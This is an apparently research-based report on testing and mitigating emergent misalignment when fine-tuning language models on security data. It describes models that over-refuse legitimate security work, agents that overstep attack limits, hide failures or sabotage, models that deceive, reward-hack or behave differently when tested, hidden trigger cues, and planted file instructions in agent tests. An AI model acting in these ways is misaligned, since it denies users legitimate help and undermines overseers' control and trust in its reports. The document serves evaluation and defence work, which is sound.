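Both results are encouraging for vulnerable code, but they may not extend to written advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model could reach 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found no good learning-rate schedule for risky financial advice. A corpus that combines code with written explanations might have no single safe stopping point.

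An early-stopped model that looks safe on plain questions may still behave badly under adversarial prompts. When tested with such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved more like a model trained on secure code.

Mai and Kaczér cite work by Brown and colleagues in which the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, could strengthen or suppress EM on the same data. A developer who changes optimizers should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the data and base model stay the same.

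### What each method costs

The methods differ greatly in the extra work and access they need. The table compares them on both, and on how much of the narrow behaviour the model failed to learn.

| Method | Extra data or preparation | Access needed | Loss of the narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | 5–20% more examples | Ability to add training data | Little or none |
| Selection by perplexity gap | As above, plus several misaligned models to score candidates | Token probabilities | Little or none |
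| ContextLift | 20% more examples | Ability to add training data | Little or none |
| KL penalty | None | Control of the training program | About half for insecure code, 60% for security advice |
| Steering during training | A persona vector | Internal activity during training | None for insecure code, about 60% for security advice |
| BLOCK-EM | A sparse autoencoder, a misaligned model and a search for features | Internal activity during training | About 4% |
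| Early stopping | Tests on several saved copies | Saved copies | About 7% on average for insecure code |
| Lower learning rate | None | Control of the learning rate | About 2% for insecure code |

Most of these methods need little computing time. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes about 0.7 hours on one high-end processor, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs. They made a persona vector in less than an hour. Limited access to the model is a bigger obstacle. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service can add examples and perhaps lower the learning rate, but it usually can't steer the model or penalise its features.

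The last column is only a rough guide to lost security skill because it measures how readily a model gives flawed answers like those it was trained on. None of these studies tested whether a protected model could still solve capture-the-flag puzzles or find vulnerabilities in real code. A KL penalty might harm those skills less than the table suggests if the original model already knows most of the techniques.

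Interleaving with added context sentences is the easiest of these defences to try on a security corpus because it needs no access to the model's internals. It also has the best evidence that it works against topic cues. Perplexity-gap selection might improve it by choosing which good examples to copy, but Mai and Kaczér did not test this combination and drew their good examples at random.

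## Testing the trained model

None of these defences works in every case, so a developer still has to test the finished model. No single score is enough, because skill, refusals and broad behaviour can change independently.

Most tests need to compare the security-trained model with both the original model and a harmless-data model, which is a copy of the original trained with the same settings on the same number of harmless examples. Comparing with the original shows the whole change users will experience, and comparing with the harmless-data model shows how much of that change came from the flawed examples. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A developer who saw the same drop after training on a security corpus, and compared only with the original model, would probably attribute it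 to the exploits.

| Test | What to give the model | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Security skill | New puzzles or code, and altered versions that work the same way | No gain over the original model, or a gain that disappears on the altered versions |
| Refusal | Harmful requests, some about security and some not | More compliance than in either comparison model |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate security work | More refusals than in the original model |
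| Ordinary prompts | The EM questions and a wider set | More misaligned answers than in the harmless-data model |
| Security contexts and training formats | The same questions with likely cues added | More misaligned answers than in the harmless-data model under the same cues |
| Work as an agent | Tasks with tools and a clear limit on what the model may attack | Attempts to go outside the limit, hidden failures or sabotage |

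The harmless comparison data needs care, because who wrote the answers can affect the model's safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on ordinary questions, using either the datasets' own answers or answers the model had written itself. The models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer harmful requests. If people wrote a company's exploit records and the model wrote its harmless ones, the comparison could not separate the effect of content from the effect of authorship. The best match uses the same prompts with sound answers. Where that is impossible, the harmless answers should at least have the same kind of author, format and length as the exploit records.

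### Security skill

A test set from the same source as the training data can overstate a model's skill, because attackers often change how their code looks. Cisco tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its own Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows, were malicious. Foundation-Sec's accuracy on ordinary examples was 4.7% higher than Llama's.

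Cisco then took malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they did. Some rewrites used a command's shorter name, some assembled the command while the script was running, and some only switched letters between upper and lower case. Foundation-Sec missed some scripts of every kind, and Llama caught the ones it missed. The letter-case result is the most striking, since PowerShell ignores case and a human reader would hardly be fooled. But the samples are too small to show how common the weakness is, only that it exists. In the two worst groups, Foundation-Sec missed four scripts out of four.

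Cisco also examined the model's internal activity and found that evidence that a script was malicious was often still present, but later layers suppressed or even reversed it. Cisco suggests comparing how the two models respond internally to each family of commands, then concentrating the rewriting tests on the families where those responses differ most. Instructing the model to judge a script by its overall purpose fixed the misses for one family but caused or worsened misses in others, so a developer who changes the prompt should repeat the whole test.

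Cisco blames fine-tuning for the brittleness, and that may be right. But Foundation-Sec started from Llama's base model, not Llama Instruct, so the test didn't compare one model before and after training. Differences in the two models' general instruction training could explain some of the result, and the test included no model trained on harmless data to help separate the causes.

### Refusal and over-refusal

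Refusal tests are noisy. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, saved 150 versions and gave each one 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama 3.2 1B that differed only in their random training seed complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. Results also varied when the researchers retested the same model. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, raised average compliance in the Llama models but had no clear effect in the Mistral ones. A developer who trains one model and tests it once can't learn much from a difference of a few percentage points.

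How often a model complies is also different from how harmful its answers are. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of models' answers to requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning made Mistral's answers more toxic on average and at the extreme. Llama complied more often after fine-tuning, but its answers became only a little more toxic. The equivalent security test would record whether an answer to a request for malware would help an attacker. A general tool such as garak can supply prompts, but a developer should check what each one asks for before calling a failure a safety problem.

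A security assistant can also fail by refusing legitimate work, such as explaining a published vulnerability, writing a rule to detect an attack or working on a practice system. *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of tests that Meta released in 2024, measures how often a model refuses borderline but harmless cybersecurity requests. A developer can add pairs of requests that involve the same technique, one for an authorised exercise and the other for an attack on a system the user has no right to access. The model should help with the first and decline the second. Scoring both requests prevents a model from doing well by refusing everything or refusing nothing.

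*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it tended to refuse could also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Testers therefore need to rerun the refusal test after any fix for over-refusal.

### How scoring changes the misalignment rate

The EM questions have no answer key, so the result depends on how a judge model scores the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps nonsensical answers from being counted as misaligned.

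Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. A model with a 4% rate in one study might therefore be no better than one with a 12% rate in another.

Comparisons are much more reliable when the same rule applies to every model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a check of 509,453 scored answers at five alignment thresholds from 20 to 40. At every threshold, over 96% of the 75 retrained models were less misaligned than before retraining. The threshold seems to affect the size of a rate more than the direction of a change, which is another reason to run the comparison models instead of relying on published rates.

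How unusable answers are counted can also change the misalignment rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are only code and 35 are misaligned. The rate is 3.5% if the code answers stay in the total and 5% if they don't. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* keeps filtered answers in the total and counts them as not misaligned. This prevents the rate from rising just because a model produced more unusable answers, but it can also make a model that answers everything with code look safe. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post, recommends tracking code-like answers, off-topic answers, refusals and loss of ability separately. That seems best for a model trained on code, since readers can then work out the rate either way. The report should also state the requested answer format, because asking for structured data doubled the rate in Dickson's models.

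Even a correctly scored misaligned answer may not be a sign of EM. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets and found EM using the usual method. After reading the answers, they concluded that the method had overcounted by including kinds of answer that don't fit the definition. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular artistic tastes and one about excrement, and found that 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. A security model with a misalignment rate of 5% may likewise be responding to unusual data rather than to malice in it.

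Developers should also train each version with several random seeds. Keeping every answer the models give is worthwhile, so that a better judge can later score the old and new models together.

### EMERGE and the behaviours behind a single rate

Scoring behaviours separately shows which ones have changed, which an overall rate doesn't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark from ETH Zürich that does this for eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy. The benchmark has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour.

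For each behaviour, the researchers calculate

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from where it started to the worst possible rate. A negative value means that the model improved.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets and on harmless counterparts. The table shows the average shift over the flawed datasets for some of the behaviours.

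| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
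| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Gemma 4 31B looks fairly safe overall, but its shift in deception is larger than Qwen3-8B's. The models already gave deceptive answers 40–70% of the time before fine-tuning, so these values of Δ are large partly because the models had little room left to get worse. The average shift was −0.02 for the harmless counterparts and 0.23 for the flawed data, which is good evidence that the content of the answers caused most of the change.

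The results at both ends of the table need some caution. Ministral lost almost seven points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of most layers untouched, so it may have shown less EM because training had less effect on it.

The researchers also asked every fine-tuned model the eight EM questions. The rates tracked the overall shift well (rank correlation 0.84) but were much less informative about individual behaviours. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

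Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the EM questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Some of that shift may come from training on any code. Ministral shifted by 0.275 overall after training on secure code, far more than with any other harmless counterpart. The secure-code dataset is also the only one whose prompts mostly differ from those of its flawed partner.

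EMERGE used two judge models, which agreed with each other much more than with a human reader. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 with each other and about 0.60 with the human. The gap is partly due to the sample the human read, which deliberately included many hard cases, but two judges can also make the same mistakes.

A security company would need to adapt the EMERGE benchmark, which leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data because bad behaviour there isn't emergent. For insecure code, this removes 51 dangerous-content items, including requests for malware. The company should put these items back for the refusal test. The experiments also didn't cover exploit writeups or bad security advice, and each model had only one training run per dataset.

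### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose a developer asks each of the eight EM questions 100 times and gets no misaligned answers. If the true rate of misaligned answers is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.37%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be that high. A model with that rate would give about 3,700 misaligned answers to a million similar questions.

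The real uncertainty is greater, because a hundred answers to one question reveal little about how the model would answer others. Suppose that the eight questions were a random sample of what users ask, and that a share q of all questions would reliably produce at least one misaligned answer in 100 attempts. The chance that the sample includes none of those questions is (1 − q)⁸, which is 5% when q is about 31%. Finding no misaligned answers is therefore compatible with the model giving them on almost a third of questions. With 300 different questions and no misaligned answers, this upper limit falls to about 1%. On a fixed budget, adding questions is usually better than collecting more answers to the same ones.

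Comparing two low rates is also hard. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% with a reasonable chance of success takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. His *Calibrated Instrument* is a set of questions and statistical checks for measuring disposition drift, meaning a change in a model's stable tendencies. It includes four checks that most EM studies lack:

1. Ask the same model every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.
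2. Train models on data with a known share of harmful answers, to see how much is needed before the test notices.
3. Calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many questions.
4. When the test finds no change, report how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether models seek more resources or access than their task needs. He used another 30 to test whether they accept human oversight, and 35 harmful requests to test refusals. The first set could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B with its written reasoning switched on, but the drift had to be at least 6.5 to 11 points or so in Llama 3.1 8B, or in Qwen with reasoning off. The short refusal test could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. The judge contributed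 at most 16% of the noise, so adding questions would reduce the noise more than improving the judge.

Whether the model reasoned before answering strongly affected the results. Kaplan trained Qwen on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved no differently from a copy trained only on correct answers, but with reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer on self-interest 30 percentage points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly.

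These results come from two small models and did not involve security data. But many security products shorten or switch off reasoning to save time, and many exploit writeups contain only an answer. A developer should therefore test with reasoning on and off, and certainly test the setting customers will use.

### Security contexts and unknown cues

Testers should then ask the same ordinary questions in the settings where the product will be used, adding cues that might change the model's answers. Good cues include the product's system prompt, a sentence about a security problem, the file and answer formats in the training data, and any label or inoculation prompt from training. Testers can also mention things users are likely to bring up, such as a class, an audit or permission to test a system. They should put the same questions and cues to the model trained on harmless data, because a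 strange format can produce strange answers by itself.

Passing these tests shows only that the chosen cues did not bring out misalignment. In the original EM study, models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose appeared safe, and the results gave no sign of the cue that Dubiński and colleagues later found to trigger misalignment.

Developers can't test every possible cue, since a cue can be any combination of topic, wording, format and earlier conversation. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing a cue that occurs in one prompt in 100,000. But if that cue is an unusual file format, a customer who works with the format might include it in every prompt. A developer can reasonably claim that misalignment is rare on prompts like those tested, but not that the model has no hidden trigger.

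Examining a model's internal activity may help, but it can't replace testing the model's answers. In Kaplan's experiments, internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful data grew, even where answers given after reasoning did not change. But training on correct advice moved Qwen's reading for power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. A large internal change is a good reason to look for more cues, but is not enough by itself to show harm.

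Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Kaplan's judges thought his questions looked a lot like test questions, but answers to the most artificial-looking ones did not drift less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring about accidental changes, but it is weak evidence about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

### Behaviour as an agent

A security agent runs commands, so its answers in conversation are only indirect evidence of what it will do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that memory, tools or an assigned role can change a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, for example, a model remained misaligned on agent tasks after its chat answers looked aligned.

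A developer can test the agent on a practice network by telling it which machines it may attack and making the easiest route to the goal run through a machine that is off limits. The developer can check whether the agent respects the limit and whether it admits failure when it can't reach the goal. A file on the network could also contain an instruction to attack something else, which the agent should ignore. Kaplan's preliminary set of tests covered honest reporting of failure and resistance to planted instructions, but his main experiments used only chat. The network must have no connection to real systems, because an agent that ignores its limits will carry out an actual attack.

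Comparing the trained model with the original can mislead, because the original may stay within the limit only because it lacks the skill to break into anything. The trained model would then look worse simply for being more capable. Counting attempts as well as successful attacks reduces this problem. It also helps to include some forbidden machines that the original model can break into, so that both models have an opportunity to misbehave.
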